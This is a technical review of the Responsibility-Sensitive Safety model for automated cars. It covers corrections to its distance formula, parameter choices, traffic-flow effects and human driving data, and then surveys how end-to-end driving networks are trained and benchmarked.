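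The proofs so far were all on paper, where mistakes are easy to miss. Nima Roohi and colleagues considered how to check RSS by computer in their 2018 paper *Self-driving vehicle verification towards a benchmark*. According to Hasuo, they argued that no existing automatic tool was suited to the task. Hasuo himself recommended theorem provers that a person guides step by step.

*Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP* (Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, 2021) uses the Isabelle/HOL theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS distance rule do not collide, first for two cars and then for any number in a line. The proofs took about three months of one person's work. They cover a small part of RSS, since the model has a single lane where no car reverses, and it leaves out lane changes, junctions and pedestrians.

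The work also exposed holes in the paper proof. One was an unstated assumption that if the rear car is behind the front one at the beginning and end of the response time, they cannot have collided in between. Suppose the rear car is doing 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s², while the front car, 1.5 metres ahead, is doing 14 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s². After one second, the equations put the rear car half a metre behind. After 0.6 seconds, though, they put it 30 centimetres inside the front car. Crisafulli and colleagues also found that the paper proof treated the moment when a braking car comes to a halt too loosely. They solved these problems by dividing the response time into much shorter steps and checking each one. The conclusion survived for their scenario. (Two cars at these speeds and 1.5 metres apart would already be breaking the distance rule, so the example is a counterexample to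 the reasoning and not to RSS.)

### Errors in the distance formula

Other researchers found mistakes in the formula itself. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected one that Thusitha Parakrama, an engineer at a car parts company, had pointed out on LinkedIn. The early derivation assumed that the rear car travels for the whole response time at the speed it reaches only at the end. This made the safe distance too long by ½·a_accel·ρ², or 1 metre with the values used above. The October 2018 version has the correct term. Braun also noticed that the early formula accounted for the size of the vehicles by averaging their lengths. For a 20-metre lorry and a 4-metre car, the average is 12 metres, but a point 12 metres from the lorry's rear axle is still somewhere in the middle of the lorry. Measuring from bumper to bumper avoids this.

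Both errors are harmless or easy to fix, and Braun thought they did not affect the paper's main point. A more serious problem appears when the rear car has the better brakes. Hasuo marks the assumption that b_min is smaller than b_max as crucial to the proof. If b_min is larger, the cars can collide while both are still moving, and a formula that compares only where they stop does not rule this out.

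Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car immediately starts braking at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 20 metres during the response time and 25 while braking, and the front car travels 50 metres before it stops. The formula gives 20 + 25 − 50 = −5, and it replaces negative results with zero, so the safe distance is zero.

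| Time since the front car began braking | Rear car's speed | Front car's speed | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 0 |
| 1 s | 20 m/s | 16 m/s | −2 m |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | 12 m/s | −4 m |
| 3.5 s | 0 | 6 m/s | +0.5 m |
| 5 s | 0 | 0 | +5 m |

The gap shrinks by 4 metres before it grows again, so a rear car that started 3 metres behind would hit the front car. The final positions look safe only because the equations let the rear car pass through the front one and drop back.

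Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, reported this problem and proposed a correction. Weast worked at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, and the study was part of a joint project to check RSS from outside and improve it. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, later found that the correction lacked a condition. In the notation used here, their formula for the troublesome case is

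d_min = max(0, (v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a_accel + b_max)·ρ² + (v_r − v_f + (a_accel + b_max)·ρ)²/(2·(b_min − b_max)))

The first two terms are how much the gap shrinks during the response time, and the last is how much it shrinks from then until the speeds are equal. For the cars in the table, the total is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 metres.

The formula applies when b_min is larger than b_max, the rear car is faster than the front car at the end of the response time, and the rear car would stop no later than the front car. Koopman and colleagues had left out the last condition. If the front car stops first, the original formula is correct. Leaving out the condition makes the distance too long. In one example from Sidorenko and colleagues, the result is 38.2 metres instead of 32.2.

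Good brakes alone do not cause this error. If engineers calculate the distance with a b_min of 4 m/s² and a b_max of 8 m/s², and the car then brakes at 9 m/s², it is always further back than they assumed, so the proof still holds. The error can arise when they enter a b_min larger than b_max. They might do that for a robot car with excellent brakes behind a loaded lorry, because it shortens the required gap. They could instead assume that the lorry might also brake at 8 m/s², which gives a gap of 20 metres in the example. With the corrected formula, a gap of 4 metres gives the same protection, provided that the lorry cannot brake harder than 4 m/s².

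### Tyres, slopes and ice

How hard a lorry can brake depends on its brakes, its tyres and the road. Koopman and colleagues work through the physics and find that neither b_max nor b_min is easy to guarantee.

The front car might stop faster than expected. Friction between tyre and road limits braking, and the maximum friction force is a coefficient μ multiplied by the force pressing the tyre onto the road. Most cars are not designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but μ exceeds 1 for some materials, so a strict proof could not rely on that limit without also restricting which tyres people may fit. Braking also depends on the strength of the driver's leg, and some owners fit better brakes or change the aerodynamics. A limit such as 8 m/s² is therefore a statistical claim that may hold for nearly all drivers nearly all the time.

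The self-driving car, by contrast, may brake worse than expected. Its brakes can overheat, get wet or wear out, and its tyres may be cold or low on tread. A car using most of its grip to get round a bend also has little left for stopping, because the tyres supply both the turning force and the braking force.

A downhill slope reduces braking because gravity pulls the car forward and the tyres press slightly less firmly on the road. On a slope of angle θ, the maximum deceleration is g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ). On level ice with a friction coefficient μ of 0.1, a car can brake at about 1 m/s². On a 5 per cent downhill slope, it can brake at only about 0.5 m/s², which doubles the stopping distance. On a 10 per cent slope, gravity cancels the braking, so no following distance is long enough.

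Koopman and colleagues consider changes in conditions during braking especially difficult. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 m/s, 102.75 metres apart. The front car stops on dry tarmac at 8 m/s². The rear car responds after a second, as the model requires, but on a slippery road it can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4. In the worst case, it needs 43 metres more than it has and hits the stationary front car at 16 m/s (58 km/h), even though both cars followed the rules based on the conditions they assumed.

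Using the worst possible values everywhere would restore some of the guarantee, but a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill would be useless on a flat, dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to drive, into many small "micro" domains, such as dry, level roads or icy slopes, each with its own strict limits. Engineers can then prove safety within each domain where a proof is possible. The researchers also considered feeding probability distributions through the RSS equations, but rejected the idea because it would lose much of the benefit of a proof.

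This is a sensible way to organize the problem because it concentrates the uncertainty in one question, whether the car has correctly recognized the conditions it is driving in. The answer is still a probability, so the overall safety claim is probabilistic too. The car must also notice the change of domain early enough to widen the gap, which is hard when a patch of ice lies just beyond a bend.

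### Errors in perception

The proof assumes that the sensing state is correct, but every sensor has errors. If a car at 30 m/s overestimates the speed of the car in front by 1 m/s, it calculates a safe distance about 4 metres too short. Engineers can allow for errors of a known size by using the lowest plausible speed for the car in front and the shortest plausible gap. Hasuo cites two research projects that build this tolerance into RSS rules.

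Not all errors have a known maximum size, however. Koopman and colleagues point out a small probability that a run of sensor readings could all be badly wrong. Averaging more readings lowers this risk, but a car that has to brake within a second may not have time to collect enough to bring it down to one in a billion hours. More readings of the same kind also may not help if the car has a faulty picture of its surroundings.

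Failing to detect a vehicle is worse than measuring it inaccurately. The planner checks its distance only to the road users in its sensing state and any it assumes might be hidden. If the perception software misses a stationary lorry in plain view, the planner can satisfy every RSS formula while driving into the back of it. A larger safety margin doesn't help, because the planner has no vehicle to apply it to. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave this kind of failure to statistical testing, which they say would require about 100,000 hours of recorded driving if the car combines several sensing systems.

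## How RSS distances compare with the way people drive

Cautious assumptions strengthen the RSS guarantee but also lengthen the required following distance. A car that stays 100 metres behind the next one on a busy motorway may be slower than its passengers would like, and other drivers will move into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned in 2017 that an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Whether an RSS car does so depends mainly on the values used in the formula.

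### One formula, 39 to 182 metres

At 30 m/s, the illustrative values used so far give a safe distance of 102.75 metres. If the car responds in 0.5 seconds and commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to about 39 metres, a gap of 1.3 seconds. The harder braking alone would reduce the distance to 60 metres, and the faster response alone would reduce it to 79.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software library, suggests a response time of 1 second for the automated car and 2 seconds for all other road users, because the software may not be able to identify which of them are automated. It assumes acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s² and takes its braking values, 4 and 8 m/s², from a rule of thumb taught in German driving schools. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates a standard's list of dangerous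 traffic scenarios into formal logic, uses less cautious values. The resulting distances roughly match another German rule, that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h.

| Values (b_max is 8 m/s² throughout) | ρ | a_accel | b_min | Gap at 30 m/s | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 103 m | 3.4 |
| Faster response and harder braking | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 |
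| Intel, automated car | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 116 m | 3.9 |
| Intel, human driver | 2 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 182 m | 6.1 |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 53 m | 1.8 |

RSS assumes that the rear car might accelerate before it brakes, which adds a lot to the required gap at low speeds. Intel calculates that at 50 km/h, with a two-second response time, assuming 4 m/s² of acceleration increases the gap from 40 metres to about 80. The German rule of thumb gives 25 metres. Intel therefore suggests assuming that cars accelerate only up to the speed limit, which would remove the extra distance for a car already driving at the limit.

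With the 39-metre gap, the car must always be able to brake at 6 m/s². On a level road, this requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the illustrative braking value. A car using the shorter gap therefore has to detect slippery roads sooner.

### How often people break the rule

Several studies have checked recordings of ordinary traffic against a safe-distance rule, though most used a rule similar to RSS rather than RSS itself.

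Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, used video recordings of 2,442 vehicles on Lankershim Boulevard and 6,101 on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, made in the morning rush hour in June 2005. Their rule assumes that both cars brake at 8 m/s² and that the rear car holds its speed until it reacts, so at equal speeds the safe gap is the speed multiplied by the reaction time. With a human reaction time of 2 seconds, and leaving out gaps more than five times the safe distance, 52 per cent of the gaps on the boulevard and 61 per cent of those on the highway were too short. If automated cars with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds had driven in exactly the same way, the shares would have been 3 and 1 per cent.

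They concluded that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit in with traffic. Under RSS, this depends on the automated car braking as hard as the car in front. At 20 m/s, their automated car needs a gap of 6 metres behind a car at the same speed, but RSS with the illustrative values requires 56.5 metres. At any two speeds for which the two-second human rule requires a gap, RSS with those values requires a longer one. At least 52 and 61 per cent of the gaps counted were therefore too short for RSS, because every driver who failed the human test would also have broken RSS.

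*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* applies the RSS formulas to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. With the values in the table, it finds 99,656 pairs of cars that broke the RSS distances at some point. This count includes breaches that lasted only an instant, so it does not give the share of driving time spent in breach. Some pairs may also have been in neighbouring lanes, since the study's lateral values require about 1.1 metres between two cars driving straight.

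Two studies of legal safe-distance rules found better compliance. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll examined recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. With an assumed reaction time of 1 second, drivers were too close to the car in front about 8 per cent of the time in Germany and 4 per cent in China. Esterle and colleagues note that earlier work found far fewer violations because it left out reaction time. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) covers 14.3 million data points from Waymo's recordings. Just over half of drivers kept strictly to the distance rule, and most of the others broke it only slightly.

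Estimates of how often people drive unsafely range from 1 to 61 per cent, so an estimate means little unless it is given with the reaction time and braking rate it assumes.

The studies also do not report how often a short gap led to a near-crash. A short gap becomes dangerous when the driver in front brakes hard and the one behind reacts slowly, and the two seldom happen together. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, accepts that people often follow too closely and cut in when it is "provably unsafe", mostly without crashing. Short gaps do cause some crashes, though, and the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV) carried out *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because such crashes were increasing.

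Data from Shanghai come closer to measuring real danger. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, took 6,146 cases of one car following another on a motorway, of which 223 were near-crashes. They combined RSS with two standard controllers and compared the results with what the human drivers had done. The controllers were the intelligent driver model, which follows the car in front by a simple formula, and model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes less severe. An earlier version, Hassanin, Wang and Wu (2021), *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios*, gives 88 per cent. In most near-crashes, the average shortest time to collision rose from about 1.5 seconds to 3.4 with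 the intelligent driver model, and from 1.65 to 4.1 with model predictive control.

These improvements are large, but the reported comparison is with human drivers, not with the same controllers without RSS. Human drivers get distracted and controllers don't, so some of the benefit may not come from the RSS distance.

### Fitting the values to human driving

Engineers can choose the parameters to match a rule of thumb, as *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* does, or estimate them from recorded driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) finds values by optimization, using both safe and dangerous driving in Los Angeles, and doesn't need many recorded collisions. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites a method for choosing parameters from the highD dataset. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how other vehicles will move, continually estimates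 limits on acceleration, braking and sideways movement from the paths vehicles have just taken. The limits can therefore differ between wet and dry roads, or between cautious and aggressive drivers, which makes the model less conservative.

The proof still holds with looser values as long as b_min is no larger than b_max, but it covers fewer of the situations that can occur on the road. Ordinary driving contains few emergency stops, so a b_max estimated from it can easily be too low. Suppose engineers find that nobody in their recordings braked harder than 6 m/s² and use that as b_max, with a b_min of 5 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 seconds. The safe distance at 30 m/s is then 36 metres. If the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car can hit the stationary car at almost 50 km/h. Under RSS, the automated car would again not be responsible, because the driver in front exceeded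 a limit taken from recordings that happened to contain no harder braking.

Data on human driving can also make too short a gap look safe. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers who calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins in Shanghai noticed that drivers foresaw danger and acted early. A driver who has already eased off the accelerator can manage with a shorter gap than the formula suggests. If engineers copy the gap but not the foresight, their car is less safe than the drivers it imitates.

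Hassanin and colleagues considered the original RSS too conservative, so they replaced the maximum acceleration in the formula with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier (zero if it was braking). They also added a small gap for when both cars have stopped. At a steady 30 m/s, using the illustrative values, the first change alone reduces the RSS distance from 103 metres to 86. The modified cars drove faster on average and accelerated more comfortably, although the researchers had to adjust both controllers because the change caused some unstable acceleration.

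The guarantee still holds after this change only if the car accelerates no harder during the response time than it did before. A car can largely control its own acceleration, so relying on this is safer than guessing how hard other drivers will brake. Intel rejected a similar idea, partly because its software would also have to account for unintended acceleration, for instance on a downhill slope. The other reason was that if regulators adopted the formulas as law, the car would have to keep the full distance regardless of its planned acceleration.

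### Traffic flow, merging and cut-ins

Mobileye's *Vision Zero* paper makes its strongest claim about traffic in its full title, which promises to eliminate accidents "without compromising traffic throughput". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h increases travel time by about two thirds, whereas their system would brake gently, and only when a driver was not being careful. They estimate that it would prevent roughly 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. By comparison, an American study found that existing warning and emergency braking systems reduced front-to-rear crashes with injuries by 64 per cent. The 99 per cent estimate depends on an assumption about the sensors, and the paper contains no traffic simulation.

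The throughput claim is doubtful with the illustrative values. If more than half of the gaps on a busy road are too short, the system would be braking much of the time. A lane full of 5-metre-long cars, all travelling at 30 m/s and keeping exactly the required distance, would carry about 1,000 cars an hour, against about 1,660 with two-second gaps. Slowing down would raise this to at most about 1,300 an hour, at 37 km/h. With the 39-metre gap, the lane could carry 2,450 an hour at 30 m/s. Mobileye may therefore be right about throughput for cars that respond quickly and reliably brake hard, but the claim is less plausible for human drivers, for whom it proposed the system.

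In simulations by Hassanin and colleagues, the modified version drove faster and followed more closely than the original, which suggests that looser settings help the car that uses them. The simulations cover one car following another, so they do not show how traffic behaves when many cars keep these distances.

Merging requires even more room, because the car needs a safe distance both ahead and behind. At 30 m/s, Intel's suggested values give 116 metres ahead and 182 metres behind, where the driver may be human. Including the car itself, the total is about 300 metres, compared with 113 metres under the half-the-speed rule. People often accept less room than the law requires. Esterle and colleagues found that in both countries, about one lane change in four left an unsafe gap to the car behind.

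Intel acknowledges that too large a difference between the two braking values would make it impossible to take part in dense traffic. The sideways values are also restrictive. When two cars 2 metres wide drive in the middle of adjacent 3-metre lanes, each has half a metre between its side and the line. If a car can brake sideways only as hard as it can accelerate sideways, and its driver takes 2 seconds to respond, it must keep its sideways acceleration below 0.1 m/s² to stay within that half-metre. A lane change would then take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore allows harder sideways braking, but a lane change still takes at least twice the response time.

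Intel's marketing fact sheet, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, by contrast, presents the model as a way to drive assertively, up to a precisely defined limit, where other automated cars are so cautious that they frustrate people. It cites test cars on the busy streets of Jerusalem as evidence. Both accounts can be true, because a precisely defined limit lets a planner use all the room up to it. How much room there is depends on the parameters, and the fact sheet does not give the ones used in Jerusalem.

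Drivers who leave long gaps also worry that others will keep moving into them. In Althoff and Lösch's Los Angeles data, around a quarter of merges were into gaps that were already too short for a human driver (24 per cent on the boulevard, 29 per cent on the highway), so driving close to the car in front does not keep people out. After the merge, the new gap was unsafe for a human driver behind in 48 per cent of cases on the boulevard and 79 per cent on the highway. For an automated car with a 0.3-second reaction time, the figures were 11 and 14 per cent. Althoff and Lösch saw no increased risk of cut-ins for automated cars that keep the same gaps as people, but we can infer little from this about a car that leaves 100 metres.

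With the illustrative values, each cut-in can lead to unpleasant braking. Suppose another car moves in 50 metres ahead, at the same 30 m/s (108 km/h). Braking at 4 m/s² to restore a safe distance takes about one and a half seconds after the response time and slows the following car to 87 km/h, with other traffic behind it. If 39 metres is enough, the car does not have to brake.

### Softer models and other ways to respond

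RSS treats a gap as either safe or unsafe, so a difference of a few centimetres can decide whether a car has to brake at 4 m/s². Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre propose the fuzzy safety model, which avoids this sharp boundary. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to calculate how dangerous a situation is, and brakes in proportion to the danger. They compared it on the highD dataset with RSS and with two models from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. They report that, like human drivers, it makes mild corrections early to avoid harsh braking.

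They also object more generally to rules like RSS that prescribe how a car must drive. If regulators set such rules arbitrarily, carmakers may have to build cars that drive worse than they could, which could harm both safety and traffic flow. Mattas and colleagues would rather specify which crashes a car must be able to avoid and leave the method to the manufacturer. They designed the fuzzy model mainly for that purpose.

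A model that responds gradually can still be very cautious. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* describes a test of the fuzzy model and the UN regulation's earlier model of a "competent and careful" driver on 38 recorded near-crashes in which one car cut in on another. The earlier model did not behave like a competent and careful driver, and the fuzzy model seemed overly careful. So the fuzzy model may give a more comfortable ride than RSS, but it is hard to conclude from this test that it would let a car keep up with human traffic much better.

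Nvidia's Safety Force Field is closer to RSS. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the same kind of check on a planner, with safe distances that depend, as in RSS, on assumptions about how hard each vehicle can accelerate and brake. A car using the Safety Force Field would therefore face much the same choice between short gaps and cautious assumptions. Mattas and colleagues mention that Nvidia verified its method in simulation, but that does not show that it is less conservative than RSS.

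Hanselaar and colleagues think the bigger problem is the response to a failed check. Their test version of RSS checks the planned movement against three separate world models. If the movement breaks an RSS limit in any of them, the system replaces it with a set response such as braking. In their simulations, this version lost availability, the ability to continue the journey automatically, whenever an object stayed ahead of the car, because braking prevents a collision but does not get the car past the object. A false detection can have the same effect, and stopping can be dangerous, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing.

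Hanselaar and colleagues' own design, the Safety Shell, runs several complete driving systems side by side. It checks each system's plan against every world model and uses the most preferred plan that is safe enough. If one system's plan would hit an obstacle, another system may already have planned a lane change, and the car makes an emergency manoeuvre only if no plan is acceptable. In the simulations, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and could continue the journey more often. However, the researchers were testing their own invention and had to infer part of the RSS design from published descriptions. Their result also mostly reflects the RSS version's lack of a second plan. A car with long RSS distances could do better than that version if it had a good alternative planner, and a car with short distances would still get stuck without one.

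### Evidence about customers

Weast expects that a car which always allowed for the hardest braking of any vehicle in the world would worsen traffic and annoy other drivers. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a car that always kept the distance it needs on an icy hill. Both predictions are plausible, but they concern the most extreme settings and neither rests on a survey or sales data, so they don't establish that people would refuse to buy or use a car that keeps RSS distances.

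The studies of recorded driving measure gaps, speeds, acceleration and times to collision, but not whether a 3.4-second gap bothers passengers or how many would choose another car because of it. There appears to be no public evidence that Mobileye or a carmaker has lost customers because of RSS distances. A carmaker could gather such evidence by offering the same car with two distance settings and comparing how often people switch the system off.

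## What end-to-end driving means and how such systems are trained

RSS needs the positions and speeds of other road users, but an end-to-end system may not list them anywhere. The name "end-to-end" covers at least four kinds of system, which differ in what a person can check:

| Kind | Input | Output | What engineers train | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels to steering (ALVINN, Nvidia's 2016 network) | Images of the road | Steering command | One network, on examples of correct steering | Patterns of activity inside the network |
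| Jointly trained modules (UniAD) | Several cameras | Planned path | Detection, mapping, prediction and planning modules, tuned together | Detected objects, map, predicted movements |
| Vision-language-action models (SimLingo, Orion) | One or more cameras, route, sometimes instructions | Text and a planned path | A language model adapted to driving | The text |
| Planners with a learned world model (SafeDrive, RiSE-Drive) | Cameras, sometimes lidar | The best-rated of many candidate paths | Networks that propose paths, predict their consequences and rate them | The ratings, and in some systems the predicted movements |

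### From pixels to predicted futures

Steering directly from pixels is the oldest end-to-end approach. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image as input, and output one of 45 steering directions. It trained for half an hour on 1,200 computer-generated road images, whereas the university's vision researchers had needed months to reach similar performance with traditional methods. The van followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second, but at a fork the network could alternate between steering towards one road and the other.

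Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, repeated the idea at Nvidia with one front camera and about 72 hours of human driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey, their network steered about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as they assumed in their simulations, a person had to step in about every five minutes. The network's inner layers responded to the outline of the road, although nobody had labelled road edges in the training data. But the researchers could not say which parts of the network recognized the road and which parts controlled the steering. If such a car drifts out of its lane, engineers have no log entry showing whether it had detected the lane.

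UniAD (2023) keeps the modules of the older design but joins them in one network. It combines the camera images into a view from above. Modules for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction then exchange sets of numbers, which *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) calls task queries. These can carry more detail than a box and a label. A planner turns the result into a series of points for the car to drive through. Because engineers train the modules together, an error in the planned path during training can change how the network detects cars.

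An engineer can display UniAD's detected objects and predictions, but these don't show what the planner used. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) observes that UniAD perceives and predicts well, but its planner makes little use of the results. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows a similar failure in TransFuser++, another network with explicit detections. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. The fault lay in the planning, but the planner is part of the same network, and finding the fault does not show how to correct it.

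Vision-language-action models start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text and images, so they may recognize things that are rare in driving data. SimLingo, which uses one front camera, and Orion, which uses six cameras, can both plan a path and describe or reason about the scene in text. Guan and colleagues warn that the text may not match the path, and that a persuasive explanation does not make a model a better driver. In simulator tests where pedestrians walked in its lane, SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that did not exist, and it crashed in 87 per cent of the tests.

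Planners with a learned world model compare the consequences of different actions. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh et al., 2026) starts with a set of typical paths, discards the poor ones, and predicts how nearby road users would move if the car took each remaining path. It estimates the probability of avoiding a collision with each road user at each time step. If a car ahead brakes on a motorway, an engineer could use these estimates to see that the risk in changing lanes comes from a particular van, two seconds from now.

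SafeDrive rates a path by multiplying these probabilities. The product is useful for ranking paths but estimates the real risk poorly, because multiplying treats closely related events as independent. With 20 road users and 8 time steps, there are 160 such events, and a 99.9 per cent chance of safety for each road user at each step gives only 85 per cent overall.

*RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rare bad outcomes. The system considers 64 candidate paths, predicts four possible futures for each, and gives extra weight to the worst fifth of the estimated outcomes, so a path that is good on average but occasionally disastrous ranks lower. The predicted futures are strings of numbers without explicit positions, so a person can read the ratings but not the events behind them.

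Guan and colleagues point out that learned predictions may be least accurate in rare situations, where a planner needs them most. RSS is less exposed to this problem because it relies on assumed limits rather than forecasts.

### Imitation and compounding errors

Most end-to-end systems learn mainly by imitation. Engineers record people driving, or an expert program driving in a simulator, and adjust the network until its output matches the recording. Recordings of human driving are plentiful, and collecting them doesn't require any crashes. But the network also copies bad habits. If most drivers in the recordings follow too closely, as many did in Los Angeles, so will the network. Each recording also shows only one of the possible good choices. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that minimizes its average error may steer down the middle, toward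 the obstacle.

A more basic problem is that errors can compound. Human drivers mostly stay near the centre of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted to the edge. A small steering error can move the car into a position that is rare in the training data, where the network is more likely to make another error.

Let ε be the average probability of a mistake per step in situations like those in the recordings, and T the number of steps in a trip. If a mistake affects only the step in which it occurs, the expected number of wrong steps is εT. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is wrong too. The probability of any mistake during the trip is at most εT, and a trip has at most T wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most εT².

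A network that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the expected cost over that minute is 0.006 if errors don't compound, and the worst-case bound is 3.6. Over a ten-minute trip, the expected cost without compounding grows tenfold to 0.06, while the worst-case bound grows a hundredfold to 360.

Real networks usually do better than the bound because they recover from many small mistakes. If the car always returned to familiar driving within two seconds, each mistake would affect at most 20 steps, and the expected number of affected steps would be at most 0.12 per minute. Teaching a network to recover can therefore help as much as making its first mistake less likely.

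### Teaching a network to recover

Pomerleau warned in 1989 that a network's training examples must show how to return to the centre of the road, as well as accurate driving. Bojarski and colleagues added such examples with two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, whose images look as if the car were off-centre. They paired each image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds, and distorted the images to simulate further shifts and rotations.

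Artificial shifts cover only the errors that engineers think of. In data aggregation, the network drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into, and engineers add these examples to the training data. This corrects the mistakes that the network actually makes, but engineers have to let it make them first, which is much easier in a simulator.

In simulation, the expert is often a program that knows the exact position of everything, which can make it a poor teacher for a network that has only cameras. If the program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the network gets an example of braking for no visible reason. Guan and colleagues describe a recent project, LEAD, that reduces this problem by designing the expert around what the network can observe.

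In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator and learns from the results of its own actions to increase a numerical reward, without needing an expert's answer. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, turned 922,703 recorded scenes into simulations. A small network started with random behaviour and trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. It lost points for serious safety failures and gained them for reaching its goal and for driving safely, legally and comfortably.

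This network scored 95.2 on the largest of three sets of 15-second tests, compared with 93.5 for the recorded human driving. In all three sets, other traffic followed its recorded path. The network received exact positions instead of camera images, an advantage that a car on the road does not have. Learning directly from simulated images would have been very slow.

Xiaomi's team therefore trained a second network, which uses only cameras, to copy the first network's paths. The second network never drove in a simulator during training. It learned by imitation, although from a better teacher, so its errors can still compound.

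Reinforcement learning also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Xiaomi's team acknowledges that replayed or rule-based cars do not respond as real drivers do, and it trained the network for its road vehicles by having it also control some of the other cars. Another problem is that engineers have to specify in the reward what counts as good driving. This brings some of the human rules that learning was meant to replace back into training, although the finished car does not check them.

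### Why open-loop scores mislead

The easiest way to test a planner is to replay a recorded drive and measure how far the planned path is from the human driver's. This is an open-loop test: the recording follows the human's path whatever the planner does, so the test cannot reveal compounding errors.

A network that always drifts to the right at 9 centimetres per second ends a four-second plan 36 centimetres from the human's path. That error looks small, and the next frame resets the car to the correct position. On the road, the same drift would carry a car over the lane line in under six seconds if its side started half a metre from the line.

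Open-loop tests also penalize a safe path if the human driver chose a different one. Guan and colleagues cite evidence that a model can score well on these tests by relying heavily on the car's own speed and recent motion, with little use of its cameras. In a closed-loop test, usually run in the CARLA simulator, the system's actions change what it encounters next. UniAD's developers had tested it only in open loop. It later scored 45.8 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark.

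Even that score may be too high, because a closed-loop score can include driving done by the test's own controller. Bench2Drive uses a standard controller to convert the planned path into steering, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it often steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the model's plan. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of VAD, a similar model, hardly changed. A dummy car that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6 on the same routes.

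Bench2Drive's comfort score had a similar flaw. Across eight models, the score had a 0.97 correlation with time spent standing still, so the models that got stuck most often received the highest scores.

The main driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) criticizes both this score and measures based on reaching a goal. When a gap is too narrow to drive through, such measures cannot distinguish a correct stop from a failure.

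### NAVSIM: four seconds of real traffic

NAVSIM lies between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real sensor recordings and produces one plan, and the benchmark simulates the car following it for four seconds. Other road users keep to their recorded paths and do not react. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the first version's score:

score = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

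NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that badly fails either check scores zero.

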